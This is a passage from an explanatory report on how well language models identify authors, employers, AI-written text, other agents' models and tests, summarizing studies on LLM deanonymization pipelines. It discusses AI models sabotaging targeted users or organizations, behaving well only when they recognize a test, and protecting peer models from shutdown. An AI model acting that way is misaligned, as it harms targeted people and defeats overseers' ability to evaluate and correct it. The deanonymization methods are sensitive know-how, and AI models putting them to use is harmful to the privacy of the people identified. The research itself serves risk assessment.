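But the test failed when Piper tried it on friends who had published little under their own names. Given messages that one friend had written in a private group chat, Claude wrongly named two other members of the group, one of them Piper. Friends pick up each other's habits of speech, so a model may be able to identify a writer's social circle even when it can't identify the writer.

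Reports were just as mixed on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Olli Järviniemi, a Finnish researcher who posts there, counted the failures, unlike most people who posted about this. For *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi gave the model two short messages about the experiment itself, both translated from Finnish. In 30 tries, it named Järviniemi 12 times and Kaj Sotala, a better-known Finnish writer on the same forum, 17 times. The remaining answer was "Oliver Järviniemi".

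The model's familiarity with a person's writing explains most of the disagreement. Piper has published a great deal under her own name, her friends have published almost nothing, and many LessWrong users are somewhere in between. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that people in between should get the least consistent answers, because extra reasoning makes the most difference for them. People are also more likely to post about a startling correct guess than about a failure to identify them.

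Some of the correct guesses may also have been easier than they looked. Järviniemi gave Opus 4.7 a single bland sentence about a discussion with the writer's mother and insisted on a guess. When the model agreed to name someone, its most common answer was Scott Alexander, who is popular on LessWrong. Opus 4.7 seems to have leaned toward writers from that community before it had any real evidence, perhaps because the request sounded like something they would write. A similar bias might have helped with Piper, who often runs this kind of test. It can't explain the ICML result, because a few favorite names couldn't account for more than half of 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people.

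### When a model won't answer

The next model, Claude Opus 4.8, seemed worse at this. In the LessWrong post *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a self-described "incredibly minor Internet presence" reported that Opus 4.7 had often identified them, but that Opus 4.8 refused much more often and its guesses were always wrong. Another user reported that Opus 4.8 recognized them from 500 words of an unpublished post, but needed four rounds of persuasion to guess the author of a different piece, and then failed.

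Some users suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability, and others thought the model had lost it, but nobody in the discussion had a way to tell which was true. One user noticed that the model's reasoning before a refusal often came suspiciously close to identifying the right person.

A model that refuses to name an author may still be able to. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 which Reddit user had written each of 500 comments. They used the same short question through the programming interface and through Claude Code, supplying their own instructions and turning off the tools in both cases. Through the programming interface, the model named somebody for 296 comments and was right about 157. Through Claude Code, it named somebody for only 34 and was right about 22. When it refused, it usually cited the risk of accusing the wrong person.

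So a refusal is poor evidence that a model doesn't recognize someone. This matters for targeted sabotage, because a model could treat a user differently without saying their name.

### Subject or style?

A model might identify an author from the text's subject or from the author's writing style. Desai and colleagues tried to measure how much the subject alone reveals about who wrote a text, using 34 new papers that appeared to be written by people. They showed Opus 5.5 varying amounts of each paper and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher.

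| What Opus 5.5 received | Question | Papers for which it named an author |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

Hundreds of people may work in the field that five keywords describe, but an abstract gives a particular problem and approach, which often narrows the candidates to a few research groups. The full text added another 23 percentage points, or eight papers.

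That increase can't all be attributed to style, because the full text also contains methods, arguments and references, including some to the authors' own earlier work. The question also changed, from who works on the problem to who wrote the paper. Some of the 53% may come from style too, since the abstract is a sample of the authors' prose. The test shows that a paper's general subject isn't enough to explain the result, but it doesn't measure how much the wording contributes.

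The subject is far less useful for identifying the authors of peer reviews, since many people are qualified to review any given paper. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself. Reviewers sometimes reveal their identity by recommending their own work, and Fable 5.2 named 80% of those who did, compared with 17% of those who didn't. But only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews recommended the reviewer's own work, and they account for about a quarter of Fable 5.2's correct answers.

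The clearest hint that wording matters comes from a much smaller test, in which Järviniemi gave Opus 4.7 a 500-word text about the philosophy of science and repeatedly cut sentences from the end. Removing one sentence with an unusual, roundabout construction reduced correct answers from six out of 12 to none. The sentence contained little information about its author, so its construction probably mattered, though this is only one sentence in one text. Subject matter clearly helps too, because models could still name many authors after Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite the texts to disguise their style.

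Models also seem to remember enough about some writers to imitate them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the username and forum of 565 Reddit accounts and asked it to write two comments as each of them. They then showed it the imitations without the usernames. It recognized at least one imitation for 45% of the accounts that it knew and had already identified from real comments, but none for the accounts that it neither knew nor had identified. The model must have learned something about how some of these people write or what they write about, though the test doesn't show which.

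The models' own explanations are of limited help in understanding how they identify authors. Desai and colleagues used Gemini to check factual claims in explanations from four of the models, and it found support for 96% of the claims it could assess. But a claim about an author can be true without being the reason the model chose that author. Piper found some of the explanations absurd. Claude justified one correct answer partly by claiming that effective altruists, members of a movement she is associated with, famously love the 1942 comedy *To Be or Not to Be*.

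### Does the model know when it is right?

Fable 5.2 named the right author for 27% of all the new public texts. Someone could still act on its answers if its confidence showed which ones were likely to be right. That confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 30% confidence are right 30% of the time.

| New public texts | Accuracy | Average confidence | Answers with at least 25% confidence | Of those, correct | Wrong with at least 80% confidence, as a share of all answers |
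|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 27% | 17% | 25% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 17% | 15% | 18% | 76% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 22% | 27% | 53% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11% | 14% | 16% | 52% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 72% | 7% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2 was underconfident. For example, it gave only 27% confidence when it correctly named the *Nature Sustainability* reviewer. But its confidence levels distinguished right answers from wrong ones very well. DeepSeek's were almost useless for this. It was at least 25% confident in most of its answers, and nearly all of those were wrong.

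Fable 5.2 rarely made confident mistakes. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in about nine of some 3,100 answers, or 0.3%. Most of the 3,100 answers had low confidence, so the error rate among the confident ones was higher. The 87% also depends on who wrote the texts. If fewer of the writers were familiar to the model, it would have fewer chances to be right, and a larger share of its confident answers could be wrong.

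### What this means for most users

Most chatbot users have published very little, and these results suggest that a model could rarely name them from their writing alone. Even the least-known people in the study had published a story or posted a long comment, so they were probably easier to name than most users. None of the collections contains ordinary chat messages, which are often much shorter than the texts tested.

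A model almost certainly could not identify Tessa Holroyd from her two-sentence request about the meter import. It might identify her from her long design note if the blog she has written for years was in its training data. In practice, a coding agent would be more likely to get her name from her email address.

A model could still mistake someone with little public writing for a better-known friend or colleague, as happened in Piper's chat group. The risk of being identified is also likely to spread to less prominent writers as models improve. Fable 5.2 already names some authors whom Opus 5.5 misses, and with extra reasoning it can name some it has little information about.

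The people models recognize most easily include machine-learning researchers and programmers who post a lot online, and AI developers employ many people like that. A model that could name almost none of its users might therefore still recognize some of the staff at an AI developer, which is one of the most sensitive places it could be deployed.

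## How much does web search or a set of candidate accounts add?

A model working from memory can name only people it learned about in training. If the prompt includes an unsigned text and some information about each candidate author, the model only has to choose the best match, which it can do even when the author never appeared in its training data.

If a model had Tessa Holroyd's request about the meter import, along with short biographies of a thousand people, it could search the biographies for someone in Britain who works shifts and handles meter data, and only one person might match.

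A list of names alone helps less, but it still rules out most wrong answers. When Desai and colleagues added the public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on 2,000 of the ICML reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. The model named the right person for about nine in ten of the reviews written by listed reviewers. It still had to rely on what it had learned about those people in training, because the list contained only their names.

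### Matching accounts in four stages

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave models much more to compare. In their main experiment, they started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 active users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

Their method has four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. In the extract stage, a language model summarizes what an account's posts reveal about the person, such as their jobs and interests. In the search stage, software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's. In the reason stage, a language model reads this shortlist and picks the best match or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. In the calibrate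 stage, the researchers use a confidence score to decide which matches to accept. A stricter cut-off gives higher precision but lower recall.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method is adapted from a 2008 method for linking anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It compares lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives rare ones more weight. Its near-zero score mostly reflects how badly it works on ordinary prose. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested the original method on the kind of data it was designed for. Given two slightly inaccurate film ratings, the method identified the right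 person among 1,000 Netflix users 56% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5.

At 99% precision, nearly all of Lermen and colleagues' gain came after the search stage, when recall rose from 4.4% to 45.1%. They credit the reason stage, because embeddings often ranked the right account near the top but not first, and a model that read the shortlist could pick it out. But the way confidence was measured also changed. The search-only version used the gap in similarity between the two closest candidates, while the full version used the checking model's confidence, so some of the improvement came from the calibrate stage.

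The 45.1% figure is less certain than it looks. A separate analysis of pool size in the same paper gives 33.0% for 89,000 candidates at the same precision, and the difference is unexplained. At 99% precision, about 445 correct matches allow only four wrong ones, so a few extra mistakes can change the result a lot.

### When the agent has to find its own candidates

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent with web search could identify people without a list of candidate accounts. They gave it a description of each of 338 Hacker News users, leaving out names, links and account names. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, a precision of 90%. For nearly all the others, it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

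The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who asked for career advice about software engineering, with 90% precision. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, many of the career posts contained only generic talk about programming jobs.

They also tried the agent on interviews that Anthropic had redacted and published, in which 125 scientists described how they used AI. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent named 11 and was apparently right about nine. The researchers had no answer key, so they checked the matches by hand and rejected two that contradicted the transcripts.

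In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for all 1,250 people in the same collection, most of whom were not scientists. They repeatedly got the same name for 43 people (3.4%), although a model can repeat a wrong name. The rate of nine in 33 is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could identify a typical participant.

Wen and Li measured what search adds using 822 artificial interviews about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. A language model wrote each interview from facts on the person's public web pages, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. Three open models named between 15% and 28% of the people without search. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, reached 47–48% with search, as high as any closed model in the test.

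Kimi K3 used search to confirm a guess in about half of its correct answers, searching for the right name before any result had mentioned it. In most of the others, the name appeared in the results first. When Wen and Li reran the model without search, it still named 81% of the people it had guessed, but only 25% of those it had found by searching.

The main difficulty was getting the right person's name into the search results. When it appeared there, models answered correctly 91% of the time, but even the best configuration found it for only 53% of the interviews. On average, models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li think this is because a professor's university, field and publications are all online and together describe one person, while many actors share the same credits.

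Since a model wrote these interviews, they contain facts about the real people but none of their writing style. News articles have some of the journalist's style but usually say little about the journalist. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, that listed 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 articles. The list included the right journalist 1.2% of the time when the agent used web search and the model's memory, and 78.1% of the time when it had a prepared database of journalists and samples of their work.

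That agent also used stylometry, the measurement of writing habits such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. These measurements raised its F1 score from 0.50 to 0.65 when it had to decide whether a particular journalist had written an article. This is still weak, because half the articles were by that journalist, so calling every article a match would score 0.67 by the usual formula.

### The size of the pool, and who is in it

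Lermen and colleagues varied the number of candidate Hacker News accounts and found that recall at 90% precision fell slowly as the pool grew.

| Candidates | Search only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 100 | 74% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| 89,000 | 27% | 55% |
| 1 million (projected) | 12% | 45% |

With reasoning, recall falls by about nine percentage points each time the pool of candidate accounts grows tenfold. The last row assumes that this trend continues, and nobody has tested a pool that large.

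How similar the candidates are can matter more than how many there are. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave the open model Qwen2.5-72B a paper's title and abstract, along with five possible authors. They took the smallest group of names to which the model assigned at least half of its confidence and checked whether the true author was in it. The last column shows the result expected from picking the same number of names at random.

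| Source of the other four candidates | Average names in group | True author included | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random researchers | 1.8 | 84% | 36% |
| Similar researchers, from Semantic Scholar | 2.0 | 62% | 39% |
| Similar researchers, from OpenAlex | 2.8 | 52% | 56% |

Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are databases of research papers, and the candidates from OpenAlex seem to have been closer matches to the true author. With the OpenAlex candidates, the model did no better than chance by this measure, even when it had only five names to choose from. An abstract shows what subject its author works on, which is little help when every candidate works on the same subject.

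Most of these tests also guarantee that the right person is in the pool, which may not be true in practice. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) showed how much this kind of assumption matters by asking GPT-4 Turbo whether the same person had written two newspaper articles. The model's precision was 90% when three-quarters of the pairs matched and 46% when only a quarter did.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

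precision = p × C ÷ (p × C + p × W + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the share of people who have a match in the pool. Of those people, the method matches a share C to the correct account and a share W to the wrong one. F is the share of people without a match for whom it names an account anyway. Suppose C is 50%, W is 5% and F is 1%. Precision is 91% if everyone has a match, but 32% if only one person in 100 does, because most of the accounts it names then belong to people who merely resemble the target.

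A stricter cut-off can restore precision but lowers recall. The researchers estimate that their method could still find 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, if only one person in 10,000 had one. That would require it to wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match. They tested 5,000 such people, far too few to measure such a low error rate.

### Linking one text to another

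Sometimes the candidates are texts rather than profiles of people. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a method for searching tens of thousands of texts for those by the same author as a target text. The method first uses embeddings to discard unlikely candidates, then divides the rest into small groups. A language model picks the text in each group that seems most likely to share an author with the target, and the chosen texts go on to the next round. The researchers repeat the process several times and combine the results.

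The paper describes the method's accuracy on anonymous reviews as "well above chance". With 20,000 candidates and one correct answer, guessing would succeed 0.005% of the time, so a method could be hundreds of times better than chance and still nearly always be wrong. The method also improved on earlier ones for blog posts and for emails from the energy company Enron, which are closer to what a workplace assistant might read.

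*ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) reports clearer numbers for a smaller pool of candidates. Wang and Luo removed the names from 298 signed journal reviews and tried to link each review to a paper the reviewer had written. Their method compared each review with typically 414 papers in the same broad field, using each paper's abstract and its authors' published replies to reviewers. It ranked the right paper first 35% of the time, or 56% with a stronger language model, compared with 0.5% for random ranking. It didn't need earlier reviews by the reviewer or a profile of them.

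### People who try to stay anonymous

Lermen and colleagues needed pairs of accounts already known to belong to the same person so they could score their matches. They chose Hacker News users who had put their LinkedIn address in their public profile, then had a language model remove the links, names and other direct identifiers. These users had no reason to avoid mentioning their employer or city, but someone hiding their identity might leave out both. The method would probably identify fewer such people, as the researchers acknowledge.

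They argue that the method should not make more wrong guesses about more careful people. Even if that is true, precision would fall if it correctly identified fewer of them. On Hacker News, the web agent named the wrong person for 7% of users. If it made errors at the same rate in a more careful group but correctly identified only 10% of its members, its precision would drop from 90% to below 60%.

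To avoid relying on people who had linked their accounts, the researchers also split Reddit users' histories in two, leaving a year between the halves. In a pool of 10,000 candidates, their full method matched about a third of users at 99% precision. These users are more typical than people who link their accounts, but both halves of each history came from the same account, and a person with a secret second account might use it to discuss completely different things.

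Their test on film discussions gives a better idea of what happens when people reveal little. For 9,781 Reddit users, they tried to match comments in the main film forum with comments by the same person in smaller film forums. At 90% precision, recall was 8.5% overall, ranging from 3% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

### What a deployed model has to work with

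A chat model without tools has no candidates unless the prompt supplies them. An agent with web search can look for anyone who has left enough information online. An agent working inside a company may also have a staff directory, old emails and code histories, which could help it identify employees with no public profile.

At Wexmoor Grid, the Git history would narrow the candidates to six engineers. If only one of them works shifts, Holroyd's mention of handing over to the night shift could be enough to identify her. If all six do, the model would need other evidence, such as earlier messages to compare with her request. Coworkers also share a subject and its jargon, like the similar researchers in Gloire and Mitra's test.

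No published experiment seems to measure how well a model can identify employees from a company directory. In the nearest case, Ko and colleagues gave a web-connected agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own group of at most 12 people, with names, email addresses and file paths masked. The agent correctly named one member by combining hints about the person's location, role and research with public career histories. It had no list of members to choose from, and for most of the other conversations it only narrowed the possibilities to a broad group.

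An agent might also identify someone without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one of them anonymized, with only one person appearing in both. When asked for an ordinary data analysis, such as whether people who write product reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still linked that person's records in 77% of cases, compared with 13% for GPT-5. The tables had only ten rows each, so the task was much easier than searching a real company's files.

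A model usually leaves a record when it looks someone up, but leaves none when it recognizes them from memory. Wen and Li could see from the search queries when a model had tried a particular name, and an operator could check an agent's searches and file access in the same way.

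## Can a model tell which organization it works for and whether a person wrote its input?

At Wexmoor Grid, the Git history shows six engineers who could have asked about the meter import, but they all work for the same electricity network. Someone who wanted to sabotage the network would have no reason to tell them apart. The saboteur might not even need the network's name, since "an electricity network in the north of England" would describe the target well enough.

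### Clues in working prompts

*LLM-Redactor* (2026), a study of ways to remove private information from prompts, lists company names, team names, internal project codenames and customer names as text that identifies an organization. Working prompts also contain other clues. In the table, an explicit clue names the organization, while an implied clue only narrows the possibilities.

| Clue | What it might look like at Wexmoor Grid | Type | How it could mislead |
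|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You assist staff at Wexmoor Grid" | Explicit | It may name a software supplier instead of the user's employer |
| Copyright header | The company's name at the top of a file | Explicit | Copied code keeps its first owner's header |
| Account email | An address at the company's domain | Explicit | Contractors may use their own firm's address |
| Email signature | A name and job title in a pasted thread | Explicit | It may belong to a customer or supplier |
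| Package or server name | "wexmoor-metering" | Explicit | Other companies may use the same package |
| Project codename | "Kestrel" | Implied | Several companies may have picked the same word |
| Jargon | A database column called "MPAN" | Implied | The whole industry uses it |

A model needs little skill to use the explicit clues. One sabotage test, described later, identifies the organization by putting "Wexmoor" in a copyright header, which a simple text search could find. But explicit clues can be wrong. Programmers often reuse open-source code, so many companies unconnected to Google have files with Google's copyright header. Email addresses also go out of date. Zhong and colleagues looked for published addresses for 70 well-known people in AI and found 59, most of which were not at the person's current organization.

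A model can infer the country and the industry from a column headed "MPAN", because an MPAN is the number that identifies an electricity supply point in Great Britain. The heading isn't enough to identify the company, because network operators, electricity suppliers and price-comparison sites all use MPANs. The names of a few substations would help more, since one main company runs the local network in each part of the country.

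Users are probably least likely to notice the account email, which the model quoted in Desai and colleagues' early run through Claude Code. A work address reveals the user's employer as well as their name. OpenClaw, another agent program, openly asks for the user's name and other information during setup.

Information about the organization can also help a model identify the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave less certain answers about the user when Zhong and colleagues provided only an email address than when they also provided a name and professional background. For well-known people in AI, it hedged less if the address used their employer's domain.

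Even with all these clues removed from the prompt, the model's provider may know the employer from billing, as *LLM-Redactor* points out.

### Naming a company from what its managers say

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from finance, where researchers want to know whether a model can predict a company's future from an old document. The test is invalid if the model remembers what happened next, so they hide the company's name and check whether the model can still guess it. They mostly use earnings calls, in which managers tell investors how the last quarter went.

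Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, used calls from early 2018 by 35 companies in the information sector, which includes software, media and telecoms. They split the managers' presentations into short passages and replaced company names, web addresses and executives' names with placeholders. Gemini 2.5 Flash still named the right company in 93% of the passages tested, and GPT-4o in 89%.

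One of Greve and Sablica's examples, from a 2015 call by the chipmaker AMD, shows how a model can identify a company after names are removed from the text. The opening still mentions a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. Many companies hold investor events in New York, but the combination of event, date and city fits AMD. They write that many language models can identify the company from this passage, while most human analysts would struggle.

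The researchers then swapped the names of products and other organizations between similar passages from different companies. Accuracy fell to 60% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-4o, so those names had provided much of the evidence, but far from all of it. Accuracy before the swap was probably higher than it would be on typical passages, because the test used only passages that contained names to swap. The models may also have seen the original transcripts in training, since the calls were years old.

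A larger study mostly avoids that last problem. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used transcripts of calls held by companies in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US firms. The calls in their main sample took place after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. Software replaced every company, person, place, product, date and number it detected, about 19% of the text. GPT-4o-mini still named the company 67% of the time, but gave the correct date of the call only 6% of the time. The software may have missed a few names, so some of the correct company identifications could come from names left in the text rather than from inference.

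Wu and colleagues also tried a more thorough method. A language model masks the text, and a second model tries to identify the company and date. If the second model succeeds, the first rewrites the sentences, and the process repeats for up to three rounds. GPT-4o-mini then named only 9% of the companies. In a seminar abstract, Mullins, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, reports that after a similar procedure was applied to more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models did no better than chance at identifying the company.

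These rates are low partly because the method keeps rewriting a text until a model fails to recognize the company. A stronger model might detect clues that this one missed, and none of these studies tested the models of late 2026. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) are more pessimistic about masking in *The Memorization Problem*, because they found that models could reconstruct names and dates from very little context.

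So removing names alone does not reliably hide a public company that is talking about its own business. But the calls in Wu and colleagues' study were relatively easy to identify, because they averaged about 9,500 tokens, were almost entirely about the company, and came from companies that investors and journalists often write about. A bug report from a private firm is typically shorter, contains less about the firm, and comes from a firm with less public coverage.

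### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to measure how often a model can identify an organization, or even its sector, from work prompts with the names removed. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) comes close. It describes itself as the first empirical study of linking anonymized prompts to their authors, but it covers people rather than their employers. Zhong and colleagues varied the organization, but they disclosed it to the model through the email address and a memory file, so their results concern how a model uses an affiliation it has been given.

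The results for authors and attributes can fill part of this gap. Models name writers who are discussed often in their training data, and they probably identify organizations the same way. A model might recognize a famous AI developer from its internal tools but have no information about Wexmoor Grid beyond the prompt. It could still use general knowledge to infer that Wexmoor runs an electricity network, as it could to guess Melbourne. Models probably also make similar mistakes about organizations. A model that infers that Linux users are men might also infer that anyone training a language model works for one of the big AI developers.

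These results can't show how accurately models identify organizations. A company should be harder to recognize than a person because hundreds of employees, contractors and programs produce its files, so it has no single writing style. But the same server names and codenames appear day after day, which gives an agent with memory many chances to connect them.

A proper test would need private files from perhaps 30 organizations, including electricity networks, banks, AI developers and ordinary businesses. Each would supply material for the same tasks, such as fixing a failed data import or summarizing an incident. If an electricity network sent only bug reports and a bakery sent only marketing emails, a model could score well just by recognizing the type of task.

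The researchers would then remove clues in stages, starting with company names and account details, then codenames and server names, and finally jargon. At each stage, the model would name the organization and its sector, or answer "don't know". The test should also include near misses, such as a company that makes electricity meters or a student analyzing public data about the grid, because someone hoping to target a real network would have to avoid flagging those by mistake.

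The most useful result would be recall at a very low false positive rate, but measuring a rate that low requires many negative cases. If a model flagged none of 3,000 unrelated sessions, researchers could be 95% confident that its false positive rate was below 0.1%. With 100 sessions, they could only say with the same confidence that it was below about 3%. Sessions from the same company also tend to resemble each other, so 3,000 sessions from three companies would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 from 300 companies.

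### Did a person write this?

Tessa Holroyd typed her own request, but most of the text in her session came from files and software, and another model may have written some of it. Whether a model can tell which text a person wrote matters partly because agents increasingly take instructions from other agents, and partly because a user's message that looks machine-written might suggest to a model that it is in a test.

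Desai and colleagues asked 72 models to judge who wrote a document's prose and, separately, who came up with its ideas. A person might write a story in their own words from a chatbot's plot, or have a chatbot write up their own argument. Each model received one document at a time, without tools or examples. The table shows how often four of the models correctly identified who wrote the prose in a sample of 860 documents.

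| | Person's ideas, person's prose | AI's ideas, person's prose | AI's ideas, AI's prose | Person's ideas, AI's prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 229 | 50 | 287 | 294 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 100% | 97% | 79% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 99% | 76% | 95% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | 56% | 90% | 53% |

The last column is the hardest partly because the researchers labeled prose as AI-written if a person's text had passed through a model at all. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words.

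On the full collection of more than 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the entirely AI-written texts, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram. It wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human documents. Its false-positive rate may be higher on new writing. It flagged about four (0.5%) of 812 recent news articles that Pangram judged to be human-written. Nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles, so some of those flags may be correct.

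In two years, models have become much better at telling whether a person wrote their input. Averaged over the four kinds of document, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Fable 5.2. Desai and colleagues think one reason is that newer models have read far more AI-written text in training, because AI now writes a large share of the web.

The models' explanations mention clues that earlier research had also found, such as hedged claims, which suggest that AI wrote the prose, and stories that spell out their moral, which suggest that AI came up with the ideas. Mistakes in the prose can suggest a human writer. In a story about a lantern and a firefly, Fable 5.2 correctly inferred from the phrase "mistook greatness with size" that a person had written the sentences.

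Some of the stated reasons made little difference to the answers. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it contained a date from before language models existed. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they reran the test without changing the dates.

These documents were essays, news articles, fiction, reviews and similar writing, averaging about 750 words. None of the results cover chat requests, and short texts are generally harder to classify. Holroyd's two sentences may be too short for a reliable answer.

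A model that correctly recognizes AI-written input can infer something about how the text was produced, but has only weak evidence about whether a person will rely on the result. If a user asks a chatbot to tidy up her bug report before she pastes it in, the prose is AI-written, but she is still waiting for the fix. The same is true when a user's main agent writes instructions for a helper agent.

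### Which company's model wrote it?

Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could name the source of AI-written text. They collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 AI developers. They then asked five models, without giving them a list to choose from, to name the developer and exact model behind each text.

| Model doing the naming | Right developer: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right developer: texts from the other eight | Right exact model: all texts |
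|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The three best models described each major developer's style similarly. They associated Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, and Gemini with clichés and invented quotes. They also identified punctuation habits, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

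The figures near 98% are recall, so they don't show how often an answer of "Anthropic" is right. The three best models each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two open models from Chinese companies. Desai and colleagues suspect distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Fable 5.2 had recognized most texts from the two previous versions of Kimi, and all three models found Claude's dry wit in K3. With most other open models, the three seem to have guessed a famous name because they didn't recognize the style.

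Exact models were much harder to name. Fable 5.2 correctly named the model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead. A new model has had little time to appear by name in training data, but it often keeps its company's style. Opus 5.5 could therefore recognize the developers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both released after it.

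None of this reveals where a model is deployed. Many companies use Claude, so a file that Claude wrote is very weak evidence that the agent reading it is working at Anthropic.

### Agents that recognize other agents

In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) tested whether an agent in a multi-agent system can tell which model the other agents run on. Dietrich did this because earlier research had found that models sometimes protect other models from being shut down. One proposed remedy is to hide the models' names, but that would do little if agents could identify the models from their writing.

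Dietrich had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyze the same political statements under the same instructions, so that Claude could not identify the writer from the subject. Claude then picked which of the four models had written each analysis and was right 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 40 labeled examples in the prompt, it reached 99.6%. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing without examples and reached only 39% with them.

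Dietrich suggests that Claude may have done better partly because it recognized its own writing. But without examples, Claude correctly labeled 97% of Gemini's texts and only 79% of its own, so it must have been using other clues too. Some were obvious. GPT-5.2 kept repeating the phrase "not verifiable as stated", and Gemini's answers can mention that Google trained it.

The 99.6% figure depends on labeled examples, which an agent at work would have only if it had already been told which model wrote which text. A small trained classifier can also identify which model wrote a text. Dietrich's classifier, which had a fifth category for unfamiliar models, scored an F1 of 0.98 on statements it had not seen before. An operator could run a similar classifier outside the agent and give the agent the result.

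Desai and colleagues cite two other studies, one on conversation and one on code. Choi and colleagues (2025) found that models in conversation reliably recognized other models from their own family, as well as well-known models from other families, such as GPT and Claude. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) found that models relied on surface features of style to identify the source of code, and could no longer do so once the researchers controlled for those features. This matters for coding agents because many companies automatically reformat code, which would remove some of those features.

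An agent that can question its colleague could also use the method in *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies the model behind an online service from one-word answers. The method counts the answers and compares them with answers collected earlier from known models. In a test of 96 services, 92 appeared to be running the model they advertised. Of the other four, one ran a different model, one might have had a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained.

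Fable 5.2 almost never identified the exact model from the prose of recent models. The method can do so because it uses fresh reference answers from each model. An agent using the same method would also need those answers, and it could not have learned them during training if the model was released after that training ended.

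## Can a model tell a test from real use?

Researchers have hardly measured whether a model can tell which organization deployed it, but they have repeatedly measured whether it can tell a test from real use, an ability they call evaluation awareness. This ability matters because AI developers and governments judge a model's safety partly by tests, and a model that recognizes a test could behave well only during the test.

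Evaluation awareness is also much easier to study. Anyone can download benchmark questions, and many people have published their chats and coding sessions, whereas few companies would share their private files. Researchers know where nearly every transcript came from, and the model has only two answers to choose from.

The earliest evidence was an anecdote from 2024, when Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find one fact in a very long prompt. The model wrote that someone may have put the fact there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

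### Showing a model a transcript

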